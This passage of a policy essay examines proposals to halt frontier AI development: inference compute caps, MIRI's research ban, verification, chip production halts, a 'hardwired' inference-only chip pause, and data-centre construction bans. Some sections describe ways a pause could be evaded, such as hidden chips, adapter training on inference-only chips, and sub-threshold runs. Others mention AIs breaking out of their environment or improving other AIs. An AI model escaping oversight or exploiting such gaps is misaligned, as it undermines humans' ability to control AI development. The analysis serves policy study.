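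A treaty could also limit inference. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes capping the computation a system uses while it runs, as well as the computation used to train it. The first cap would cover inference, which MIRI's numbers do not. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for pre-training and adding a lower one. The lower threshold would need a further condition, such as heavy use of inference, because otherwise it would make the higher one redundant.

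A limit on inference is harder to write than one on training. A user can get around a limit on operations per second by running the system for longer. At the same speed, a system performs 168 times as many operations in a week as in an hour. A limit on total operations per task has to define where one task ends. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that several organisations can share the work without knowing about one another, and that one agent can store results for another to use later. Some agents also learn as they work, which blurs the line between inference and training.

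An inference limit would go out of date too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, for open-weight models, better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score by a factor of about three each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A limit on inference compute would therefore have to fall at roughly the rate usually estimated for training.

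Scher and colleagues avoided controls on inference because these would require more invasive monitoring, but they accept that governments would need them if there were already a model that could cause a catastrophe when run. Their plan therefore depends on keeping g close to 1, so they also want to restrict the research that raises g.

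## Halting research on more capable AI

A cap on training becomes less effective as methods improve, so Article VIII of MIRI's proposed agreement also restricts research on better algorithms and better chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

Scher and colleagues nevertheless give three reasons for it. First, steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if governments could do it. Second, another jump like the transformer, with its estimated 7.2-fold saving in computing power, could undermine the agreement, especially if it improved fine-tuning or inference. Third, somebody might find an alternative to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which today's leading models depend. This alternative would probably need far less computing power,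 so a cap on compute would not stop it.

Scher and colleagues also think there is plenty left to discover. People learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist.

### The wording of Article VIII

Article VIII covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". It lists four restricted fields:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed to develop it
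- distributed training that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Halting research in the last two fields would help keep the inspections effective. A new manufacturing method might let someone make chips that inspectors never count, and a data centre with more efficient chips is easier to hide because it draws less electricity.

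Research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. Researchers could continue Controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out Banned research, and no country could help with it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. MIRI made this list long so that countries could not avoid responsibility by splitting up a project. A company in one country might, for example, hire an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

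The agreement gives the division no criteria for choosing between the two classes, so a researcher could ask for a ruling but could not predict it from the text. The United States and China could each veto the division's decisions, so either could block a ban on a method in which its own companies led. It is unclear whether a restricted project could go ahead after a veto. The director-general's 30-day emergency powers would also cover the boundaries of restricted research.

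The earlier draft that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is broader. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", however small the gain. It also covers research into every kind of AI beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues would add other kinds, such as brain-inspired AI, only if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their version restricts less research, but it gives officials more room to disagree about what is covered, because it doesn't define "significantly" and "dramatically" numerically.

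The ban on teaching and publishing conflicts with free inquiry. A lecturer could break the law by explaining a method that none of the students will ever use. Scher and colleagues answer that the restriction is necessary and would do negligible damage outside AI, though it might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". That reply will satisfy people who think superintelligence could kill everyone, but others have little reason to accept it. It would also be hard for officials to tell researchers exactly which methods to avoid without describing them.

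### Limiting publication but not the work

As one of the long-term policies in the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI suggests a narrower measure, that governments consider limiting the publication of training algorithms and "runtime improvements", meaning better ways of running a finished model. It gives the transformer as an example of a discovery that can suddenly raise capabilities, and also worries about methods for training a model on scattered computers.

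Under this measure, researchers could still look for better methods and their employers could still use them. A company that discovered the transformer under such a rule could have kept the design to itself and built on it for years. PauseAI's limits on training would still apply to the resulting models, but the company would get more capability from the training it was allowed to do.

The measure makes more sense as a way to keep powerful methods from people with home computers, whom nobody monitors and who would most likely start from published methods. But leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so the measure would mostly restrict universities and developers who publish their work, and it might even widen those companies' advantage.

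The rule would be harder to enforce than bans on illegal pornographic media, which PauseAI thinks governments could use as a model. A moderator can usually recognise an illegal image by looking at it, but an expert might need weeks of experiments to tell whether a paper contains an important training method. The rule would still be easier to enforce than MIRI's ban, since published papers are visible.

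MIRI also suggests that governments start with publication and funding. Most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so Scher and colleagues expect even modest steps to discourage dangerous work.

### AI systems that improve other AI systems

Other proposals specifically target research done by AI systems. *A Narrow Path*, from Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, includes the criterion "No AIs improving other AIs". The plan's other three conditions, as listed by the blogger starship006 (2024), rule out "unbounded" AIs and AIs that can break out of their environment, and limit general intelligence so that no system becomes superhuman at general tasks.

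In an online discussion of the plan, a critic doubted that the criterion was worth including, thinking it would prevent few dangers that the other conditions didn't already address and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. One of the plan's drafters replied that the criterion applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation. Code that people write by hand, including AI, is exempt.

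Without the exemption, ordinary software, such as a hand-written program that schedules training jobs, might count as an AI improving another AI. But developers obtain practically every modern language model by optimisation, so the criterion would still cover the case companies care about most. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code is arguably using one system found by optimisation to improve another, and so is a developer who distils a large model into a small one. Forbidding both would stop a lot of everyday work, but if the rule allows them, someone has to specify how much help from an AI is too much.

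MIRI's ban applies whether a person or an AI does the research. Its agreement requires data centres to be able to confirm that their chips are not doing prohibited research, but Scher and colleagues concede that this is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new model. They thought the problem manageable because, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by running alone. That judgement soon became outdated, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development, a large part of AI research. For automated research, it recommends milder measures than a ban, including transparency and diplomacy to keep international cooperation possible.

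Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, and that regulators should therefore focus more on other risks. He uses "want" as a metaphor for how a goal-directed system would act. Even if he is right about what such systems would do by themselves, a company could still assign AI research to its models, so a rule against this would not be redundant.

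### Four projects under each definition

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. The table applies the wording of three proposals to four projects that a laboratory might undertake.

| Project | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues | PauseAI's publication limit |
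|---|---|---|---|
| A method that halves the compute for training | Restricted | Restricted if the saving is "dramatic" | Researchers may use it but not publish it |
| An interpretability study that also improves models | Restricted if it improves frontier methods | Restricted if the improvement is "significant" | Researchers may publish all but the training method |
| A faster inference method | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers may use it but not publish it |
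| A medical imaging model | Allowed with existing methods | Allowed and encouraged | Researchers may publish, unless it contains a new general method |

*A Narrow Path*'s criterion would let people carry out all four projects by themselves, but might forbid the first three if a trained AI helped.

A method that halves the compute needed to train a model represents about eight months' progress at the usual estimate. The Research Controls division might reasonably decide that this is not "dramatic". But three such methods used together would cut compute by a factor of eight, slightly more than the transformer did. If the division judges each project separately, it could allow more progress than the jump MIRI worries about. If it instead adds up their effects, it would ban the third method even though that method is no better than the first. A method that halves only the electricity bill would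 not count as a better training method, though a more efficient chip would fall under the rule on chip design.

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. Suppose a team discovers that certain reasoning errors come from a flaw in standard training methods, and that correcting it would make every new model more capable. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, and the exceptions for safety evaluations apply to training runs. The team would have to report its discovery through a secure channel, and the division would decide whether anyone could use or publish the correction.

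A ban that covered much of this safety research could delay its own end, because Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until alignment researchers have years of demonstrated success. They say the restrictions should be as narrow as possible, and the book draft invites countries to fund alignment and interpretability research. The Controlled class could also help, since it would let safety researchers continue under review. But the agreement doesn't require the division to put their work in that class, so a cautious official could ban it.

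**Faster inference.** MIRI's rules and explanations differ on whether a ban would cover research on faster inference. The later agreement lists better methods for "training". The book draft mentions the efficiency of "use", but only for methods that create frontier models, and its definition of those methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters. However, MIRI's notes on both texts include inference algorithms among the advances that a ban would need to cover.

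Faster inference can also reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning. If a new method halved the operations needed to generate attempts, the total in the earlier example would fall only from 10 to 9 per parameter per token. But the same method would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the division could decide that this advances superintelligence. Disputes over such methods would probably be common, since MIRI's proposal would leave existing AI services running and every company that provides one wants to do so more cheaply.

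**The medical imaging model** is the easiest case. A hospital could train it with existing methods under either MIRI text, within the usual compute limits. But if the hospital's engineers found a way to train it on a hundredth as many scans, and the method also worked for language models, the division would have to judge the method separately from the application. MIRI proposes auditors for projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, so the division could send them to the hospital in the meantime.

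In all four cases, a national agency would tell researchers about the rules, but the international division would interpret them. Disputed changes to the rules would go through the same votes and vetoes as changes to the compute thresholds. PauseAI doesn't specify who would decide whether a method is too powerful to publish.

### Verification and secret research

Article IX requires each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields and penalises forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, and the researcher's own government could observe. The officials could also monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The book draft would also have the researchers' whereabouts tracked.

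MIRI thinks this is feasible because relatively few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and got 2,708. Some developers, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish such lists, so they rounded the total for leading AI companies up to about 5,000. Only hundreds of people may be critical to frontier development. David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

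Wider definitions cover many more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing every conference attendee once a year would take about 280 interviews each working day. Two large governments could manage that, but they could not interview everyone who knows how to train a small model that often.

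Secret work is therefore a serious objection to halting research. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice any project with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could be enough to develop an alternative to deep learning. This possibility is their third reason for restricting research, and it is also where their verification methods work worst.

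They rely partly on whistleblowers, to whom member countries would have to offer asylum. A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Each would still have its spies and the right to check declared training runs for unfamiliar methods. These tools seem adequate against a rival's large programme but weak against a small group, especially if AI systems do most of its research, leaving few people to interview or defect.

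The same monitoring would give governments a lot of power over individuals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could abuse its power to track researchers, but they consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international checks as safeguards. However, a superintelligence would concentrate power in human hands only if humans could control it, and MIRI doubts that they could, which weakens the comparison. The better argument from MIRI's point of view is that surveillance is preferable to extinction, but the safeguards would be just as important.

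### How far the nuclear precedent goes

MIRI's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A government commission could release whatever it thought harmless. Today the National Nuclear Security Administration makes the everyday decisions about what falls under the restrictions. MIRI wants its Research Controls division to do roughly the same job.

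The Act shows that a democracy can restrict ideas as well as materials. It is less certain whether the US Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

The precedent also fits a halt poorly because the United States continued its nuclear research in secret, so that its own scientists could build weapons and rivals could not. MIRI also cites the wartime Alsos Mission, which captured German nuclear scientists and kept them from the Soviet Union, and the American programme that recruited German rocket engineers. These are good examples of governments controlling dangerous knowledge that they wanted to use themselves. MIRI wants every government to give up the research, including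 those that are best at it.

Some of MIRI's other examples are closer. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines that prohibited certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. They were restricting their own work, though, and nobody had to search for scientists who refused. The US government also used export rules to hold back private cryptography, which, like AI algorithms, is very easy to copy, but it stopped doing so in 1996.

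Penalties would be another source of dispute. The book draft notes that the Atomic Energy Act allowed the death penalty for sharing secrets with treasonous intent, and suggests countries might treat deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues mention only fines and imprisonment when they cite the Act, although they note that treason sometimes brings harsher punishments. They also describe a gentler model, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban might need something similar.

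Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows "the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Their nuclear example supports this. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. A nuclear agreement can be worthwhile despite four failures, but MIRI believes a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Nuclear programmes also need scarce materials and large facilities, which inspectors can look for, while a small group working on a new kind of AI may need neither.

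## Halting chip production and data centres

People who want an enforceable halt tend to target hardware, because the hardware for frontier training is expensive, bulky and made by a few companies, whereas a research ban would have to reach small groups with ordinary computers. Some would close existing clusters (sets of chips wired together to share work). Others would keep the clusters open under inspection, stop factories from making new AI chips, or stop companies from building new data centres.

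The table shows what each measure would allow if governments did nothing else.

| Measure | Running existing models in large data centres | Training on chips already installed | Putting new chips in existing buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing large clusters | Stops | Continues only on small clusters | Stops once a cluster would be large |
| Monitoring clusters | Continues | Continues unless another rule forbids it | Continues |
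| Making no new AI chips | Continues | Continues | Continues until stocks run out |
| Putting up no new data centres | Continues | Continues | Continues |

### Yudkowsky's call to shut the clusters

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 open letter and published his own proposal, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in TIME on 29 March 2023. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs and shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the graphics processors that developers use for most training. Governments would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. The halt would be worldwide and indefinite, with no exemption for governments or their militaries.

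Shutting down the large clusters would stop more than training, because companies use the same kind of data centre to run finished models for customers. ChatGPT would have to shrink to what small clusters could support. Yudkowsky describes the large clusters as the computer farms "where the most powerful AIs are refined", so a data centre used only to run finished models could arguably stay open. But its owner could switch it to training by loading different software, and the article describes no inspections that would detect this.

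Yudkowsky doesn't specify how big a "large" cluster is or where the ceiling would start. He says he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology and not trained on text from the internet, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

The article is best known for its passage on enforcement. Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every GPU sold and, if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted this because he believed a single violation could kill everyone on Earth. Someone who thinks that outcome unlikely has good reason to worry more that an airstrike would start a war than about the data centre itself.

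### MIRI's declared clusters

MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, later proposed a milder agreement, written by Scher and colleagues, that would let large clusters keep running where inspectors can monitor them. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster faster than 16 Nvidia H100 chips combined to a declared site. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a laboratory could keep two servers elsewhere, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the rule.

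Factories could keep making AI chips, and inspectors would track each new chip until its owner installed it at a declared site. Owners could still use their chips to run existing models. The world's stock of computing power could therefore grow throughout the halt, so it would be important for inspectors to be able to distinguish running existing models from forbidden training.

Under Article VII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off. A company could therefore lose an existing service without having broken any rule.

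The draft also lets the agency limit bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can exchange each second. In a typical large training run, groups of chips work on different parts of the text and then combine their corrections to the parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, one exchange is about 200 gigabytes. This would take 27 minutes over a link limited to 1 gigabit a second, so a run of 100,000 steps would spend five years exchanging data. The limit would barely slow a group of chips that only answers users' questions, because those chips mostly receive and send text.

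Reinforcement learning is harder to block this way, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts and need updated parameters only occasionally. Engineers might also find training methods that exchange much less data, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on distributed training.

Keeping the chips running also assumes that existing models are safe to run. If one of them isn't, governments would need to limit inference too. Barnett and colleagues think these limits might have to prevent uncontrolled automated AI research, for example.

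### Stopping production at the factory

Monitoring alone does not stop the number of chips from growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that have paused AI training, one of which secretly starts again. The more computing power it has, the sooner it reaches the frontier frozen by the pause, and the less time its rival has to notice and respond. Gan finds that cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter such a breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one example, it lasts until month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but it is plausible that growth in computing power makes a pause harder to sustain, which is a reason to halt chip production as well as training.

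AI chip production is unusually easy to halt. For some steps, only one company in the world can do the work, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies essay. It concludes that governments could identify all the relevant facilities and prevent new ones from being built, with minimal impact on consumer hardware.

PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* looks for points where a government could intervene. One is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Most of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Another is lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can produce AI chips with an older type. PauseAI estimates that SMIC's process is about three years behind and says that many of the chips it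 produces are defective. A halt that China did not join would therefore slow Chinese production but not end it.

The limits on improving hardware in PauseAI's treaty proposal would let a factory keep producing existing designs but not faster ones. They would also eventually apply to ordinary consumer chips, which most other hardware proposals try to exempt.

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for halting the production and sale of new AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) for training clusters. It argues that secrecy won't contain dangerous models, because a determined state could steal their parameters and nobody can recall a leaked copy. The post is right about leaked models, but a thief could run one on existing chips, so stopping production would mainly keep the thief from training a better one.

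Halting production only of chips "for training clusters" would be hard to enforce. The same accelerators can train new models or run existing ones, and a chipmaker can't tell from an order which the buyer intends. If factories kept supplying chips for inference, buyers could lie about their purpose and use the chips for training. Stopping all production would prevent this, but companies that run existing models could then no longer add capacity or replace broken chips.

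### The hardwired pause

In a working paper from early October 2026, a team of 26 researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions try to avoid that choice by changing the chip. They call their plan a "hardwired" pause because the limit on training would be built into the hardware.

Factories would stop making training-capable chips, the general-purpose kind that Nvidia sells, and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. As supplies of the new chips grew, owners would phase out their old ones so that nobody could use them to restart the AI race. The plan calls for a pause of about ten years. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the plan, describes it to Nautilus as a template that others can adapt.

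The new chips would take time to arrive, so governments would first have to find the training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them. In those early years, the plan would rely on much the same inspections as MIRI's. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and another author, admits that the tools for this are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

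Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen summarised the case for general readers in Mint. ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The machines need mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss, and refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from only a few places. A few controls could therefore cut off the supply of new chips capable of training AI almost everywhere.

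The team studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has stopped. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China in joining, but he doesn't expect a solitary pause to last ten years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which a country pausing alone has a 12-month lead but would need 35.5 months of safety research before it could resume within its chosen limit on risk.

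If one of the two superpowers refused to pause, other countries could slow it down by withholding machines and materials. Fithian thinks that the superpower could still openly build up its own supply chain, and that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that the containment of nuclear weapons suggests an agreement is worth trying. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson from the same history. It credits American power with preventing most of the spread, because many allies gave up the bomb in exchange for protection, and it notes that North Korea and Pakistan ignored the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a strong objection to relying on countries' promises, but a weaker one to a plan that controls supplies, since neither of those countries could make an advanced AI chip today.

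### What an inference-only chip would prevent

Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires. Inference needs only the forward pass, while training also needs to run the backward pass and update the parameters.

On an ordinary programmable chip, this difference is hard to enforce. Both passes consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that is fast at inference can usually be fast at training too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that someone has already trained a model on Amazon's Inferentia chip, which is sold for inference. It says developers could probably do the same with other existing inference chips without significant effort. Designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training, for example by fixing the order of operations, and expect skilled engineers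 to work hard to get around the restriction. The report rates the idea's feasibility as medium and estimates that it would take one to four years. It predates the hardwired proposal, so it doesn't assess that team's design.

Designers could also build the model into the chip, as the Canadian company Taalas already does. Its first product, the HC1, encodes the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in its circuits. The chip can't run a different model, and nobody can retrain the parameters in its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had independently tested these figures when the article appeared.

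Taalas's HC1 chip holds 8 billion parameters on 815 square millimetres. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need 125 such chips. Nvidia's rival AMD has agreed to buy Taalas. However, a customer who needs a new model has to buy new chips, and analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many companies will want hardware tied to one model.

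A long pause would remove much of that drawback, as Eichengreen and his co-authors point out, because the best available model would stay the best for years. It would also make mistakes last longer. If users discovered a dangerous flaw in a model after a million chips had left the factory, the developer couldn't correct the built-in parameters. Taalas says it can change the model by altering only two metal layers of the design, but that works only for chips it hasn't finished making. Because the model can be changed this way, inspectors would have to check which model a factory was putting into its chips, as well as which type of chip it was making.

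Inference-only chips would not prevent people from using fine-tuned models. The HC1 has some ordinary memory that can hold LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves without altering its original parameters. A company could train an adapter on an ordinary chip and then load it onto thousands of inference-only chips. For a small model like Llama 3.1 8B, a few ordinary chips would be enough for the training.

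In principle, a developer could even train the adapter on the inference-only chip by making small random changes, testing each version with forward passes and keeping those that score better. This is slow, but no rule about the backward pass would stop it. Holliday says the chips could be set up to run only approved models. Regulators would then have to decide whether each new adapter creates a new model. If it does, a hospital would need approval to adapt an existing model to its own records. If it doesn't, developers could add dangerous abilities to an approved model after its safety tests.

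Holliday argues that the chips would stop recursive self-improvement through training new models, because neither a person nor an AI could train efficiently on them. But existing models could still look for better algorithms, write training code or design chips, since all of this is inference. Researchers couldn't test promising training methods at large scale until the pause ended, so they would accumulate methods to try as soon as it did.

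Inference-only chips could also help with part of the training process. An HC1 at the claimed speed would produce almost 1.5 billion tokens a day for a single user, which a developer could save as training data. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, generating and checking attempts accounts for 40% of the operations, all of them forward passes. Anyone who had hidden some training-capable chips could run those passes on legal inference-only chips, freeing the hidden ones for the work that only they can do. The results would be limited because the model built into an inference-only chip's circuits can't be updated as training proceeds.

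Cheap inference would also make it cheaper to get extra capability from existing models through repeated attempts and longer reasoning. *Beyond Training* also mentions groups of models and agentic scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), both of which would be cheaper to run on a chip that runs a model 74 times faster. So although the hardwired pause would halt the creation of new frontier models, it might speed up progress in what people can do with current ones.

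Eichengreen and his co-authors also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. They don't specify how large these would be or which research would qualify. A preserve with a thousand chips could support interpretability research and medical models, but one with 100,000 could train the next frontier model, so the countries running it would have to agree not to train one.

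The paper acknowledges that politicians may lack the patience for a long agreement and that inspectors would have to monitor the chip factories strictly. It also warns that the companies that own the approved models could become monopolists, because nobody would be allowed to train a competitor. Chips with built-in models would strengthen that position, since a customer couldn't change supplier without replacing the hardware.

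### Finding the chips that already exist

The usual objection to any pause is that somebody will continue in secret. In his article on the midterms, Krueger, who co-authored the hardwired paper, answers that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. He attributes the figure to the team's analysis but doesn't explain how they calculated it.

Fithian told Nautilus that AI chips are expensive equipment that leaves records when a factory makes them, when a dealer sells them and when the buyer claims their cost as a tax deduction. A company that buys $10 million worth of computers has a strong incentive to report the purchase to the tax authority, because it would otherwise lose the deduction. Inspectors could compare these records with the chips they find in data centres.

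This argument is convincing for ordinary businesses, but less so for a government that wants to hide chips, since that government also controls the tax records. The manufacturer's sales records would still exist abroad for imported chips, but not for those made at home. Smuggled chips are also a problem, because the documents trace them only to the last honest buyer. The team accepts that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of chips, so inspectors would still have to achieve the figure.

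Fithian also thinks they could tolerate missing some. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, over four to six months with more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. He compares hiding such a run to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of just the Mona Lisa. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. The company argued in June 2026 that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Its reasons were that the inputs are general-purpose and that whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead. Both views can be right, because a run of Astra's size needs a very large data centre, but a data centre, unlike a silo, can have an innocent explanation.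 Inspectors who know where the data centres are therefore still have to find out what happens inside them.

The share of chips that governments could safely miss depends on how many there are. Suppose the world had 20 million training-capable chips, each as fast as those that trained Astra. If governments missed one in a thousand, 20,000 would remain. A country that held them all in one cluster would need 20 to 30 months to train another Astra, and intelligence agencies might find the chips in that time. That risk seems acceptable if the aim is to stop anyone from going beyond Astra. The same miss rate would be far too high to enforce MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, because 20,000 H100s could reach it in about a day and a half.

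Algorithmic progress is the bigger threat to a ten-year pause. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, so does the number of chips needed to repeat Astra's training in the same four to six months. The table starts from 100,000 chips.

| g | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 3,100 | 98 |
| 3 | 410 | 2 |
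| 6 | 13 | Less than 1 |

The figures in the bottom right of this table are unreliable because g may well fall during a pause. A model better than Astra would also need more chips than the table shows. Still, if g is 3, the usual estimate, the hypothetical 20,000 hidden chips could match Astra's original schedule after only a year and a half.

Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge the problem. They write that the pause could last "a decade or more" depending on how fast training becomes more efficient, and that violations could become easier to hide as it does. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a paper on ways to verify AI agreements, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. Inference-only chips would help a lot by keeping new training hardware off the market. But they can't stop runs below the breakdown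 point from producing more powerful models as training becomes more efficient, so a pause of a full decade would probably also require some limit on research, with all the difficulties of Article VIII.

### Bans on new data centres

While researchers have focused on chips, American politicians have mostly targeted data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban the construction of more AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon, which opposes the bill. The sponsors say it will stop a global race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet". A separate bill, which Sanders introduced with Casar in September, would restrict AI development itself.

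As the Free Beacon describes it, the bill would let companies keep training models in their existing data centres. Its effect on new chips is less clear. "Additional AI computing power" could include new servers in an old building, but "construction" suggests that the ban applies to the building itself. If it does, a company could replace its old chips with better ones. If new chips did 40 per cent more work per unit of electricity each year, a data centre with a fixed power supply could double its computing power in about two years without any building work.

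The export ban is meant to keep companies from building the same computing power in another country. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as an export. An American company can order chips from a factory in Taiwan and have them sent straight to a data centre in the Middle East without passing through the United States. It could also rent computing power from a foreign owner. A domestic construction ban with a narrow export rule would therefore move some training abroad, perhaps to places that American inspectors cannot enter.

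State proposals have the same gap on a smaller scale. Krueger recounts that Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas in November 2026 after a campaign focused on an immediate moratorium on data-centre construction. OpenAI trained Astra in Texas. A moratorium on construction alone would leave Stargate running, and OpenAI could train Astra's successor there. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor Kelly Ayotte adopted the call for a moratorium and won re-election. Her state has no frontier cluster of Stargate's size, so a moratorium there would mainly affect where companies build next.

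Voters also decided 41 ballot measures related to data centres that month, and Krueger, citing CNBC, writes that 40 went against the industry. This doesn't show that 40 places halted construction, let alone AI training, because a measure can go against the industry on taxes, zoning, water or electricity prices. Local measures also bind only the places that pass them, so a developer can usually look for land in the next county.

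People who want to stop a data centre near their homes may have no objection to AI. Krueger mentions higher power bills and new server farms nearby as reasons for the backlash, though he thinks voters also want a pause on development. If a town rejects a data centre because of its noise and the company builds it elsewhere, the town has achieved its aim, but someone worried about superintelligence has not.

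### Krueger's objection and the case for a first step

Krueger argues that a moratorium on new data centres "isn't enough" because AI development depends on chips, and he wants Congress to target those directly. A construction ban leaves today's training-capable chips in use. It also doesn't stop factories from making more, which owners can install in existing buildings or in other countries. An inference-only chip, by contrast, would not help a frontier developer even if someone stole it or smuggled it abroad.

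Construction bans have some practical advantages. Local and state governments already decide where companies may build, so they could impose a ban without a treaty or a new type of chip. Compliance is easy to check, because a large data centre takes many months to build and is visible from the road. If developers have run out of space or electricity in their existing buildings, a ban would also limit how many new chips they can use, however many the factories produce.

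How much a construction ban would slow AI depends heavily on when it starts. It would stop the stock of computing power from growing but wouldn't reduce it, so a ban in 2027 would freeze a smaller stock than one in 2029. A ban would also slow AI more if the most important research needed ever larger experiments than if developers could keep improving their methods on the clusters they have.

A national ban could also be a bargaining position. Holliday hopes that an American pause would interest China, and a ban on construction might do so because it would be a costly and visible sign that the United States was serious. China could instead use the ban to catch up by building faster. The ban's supporters would then need an agreement with China quickly, before the American lead disappeared.

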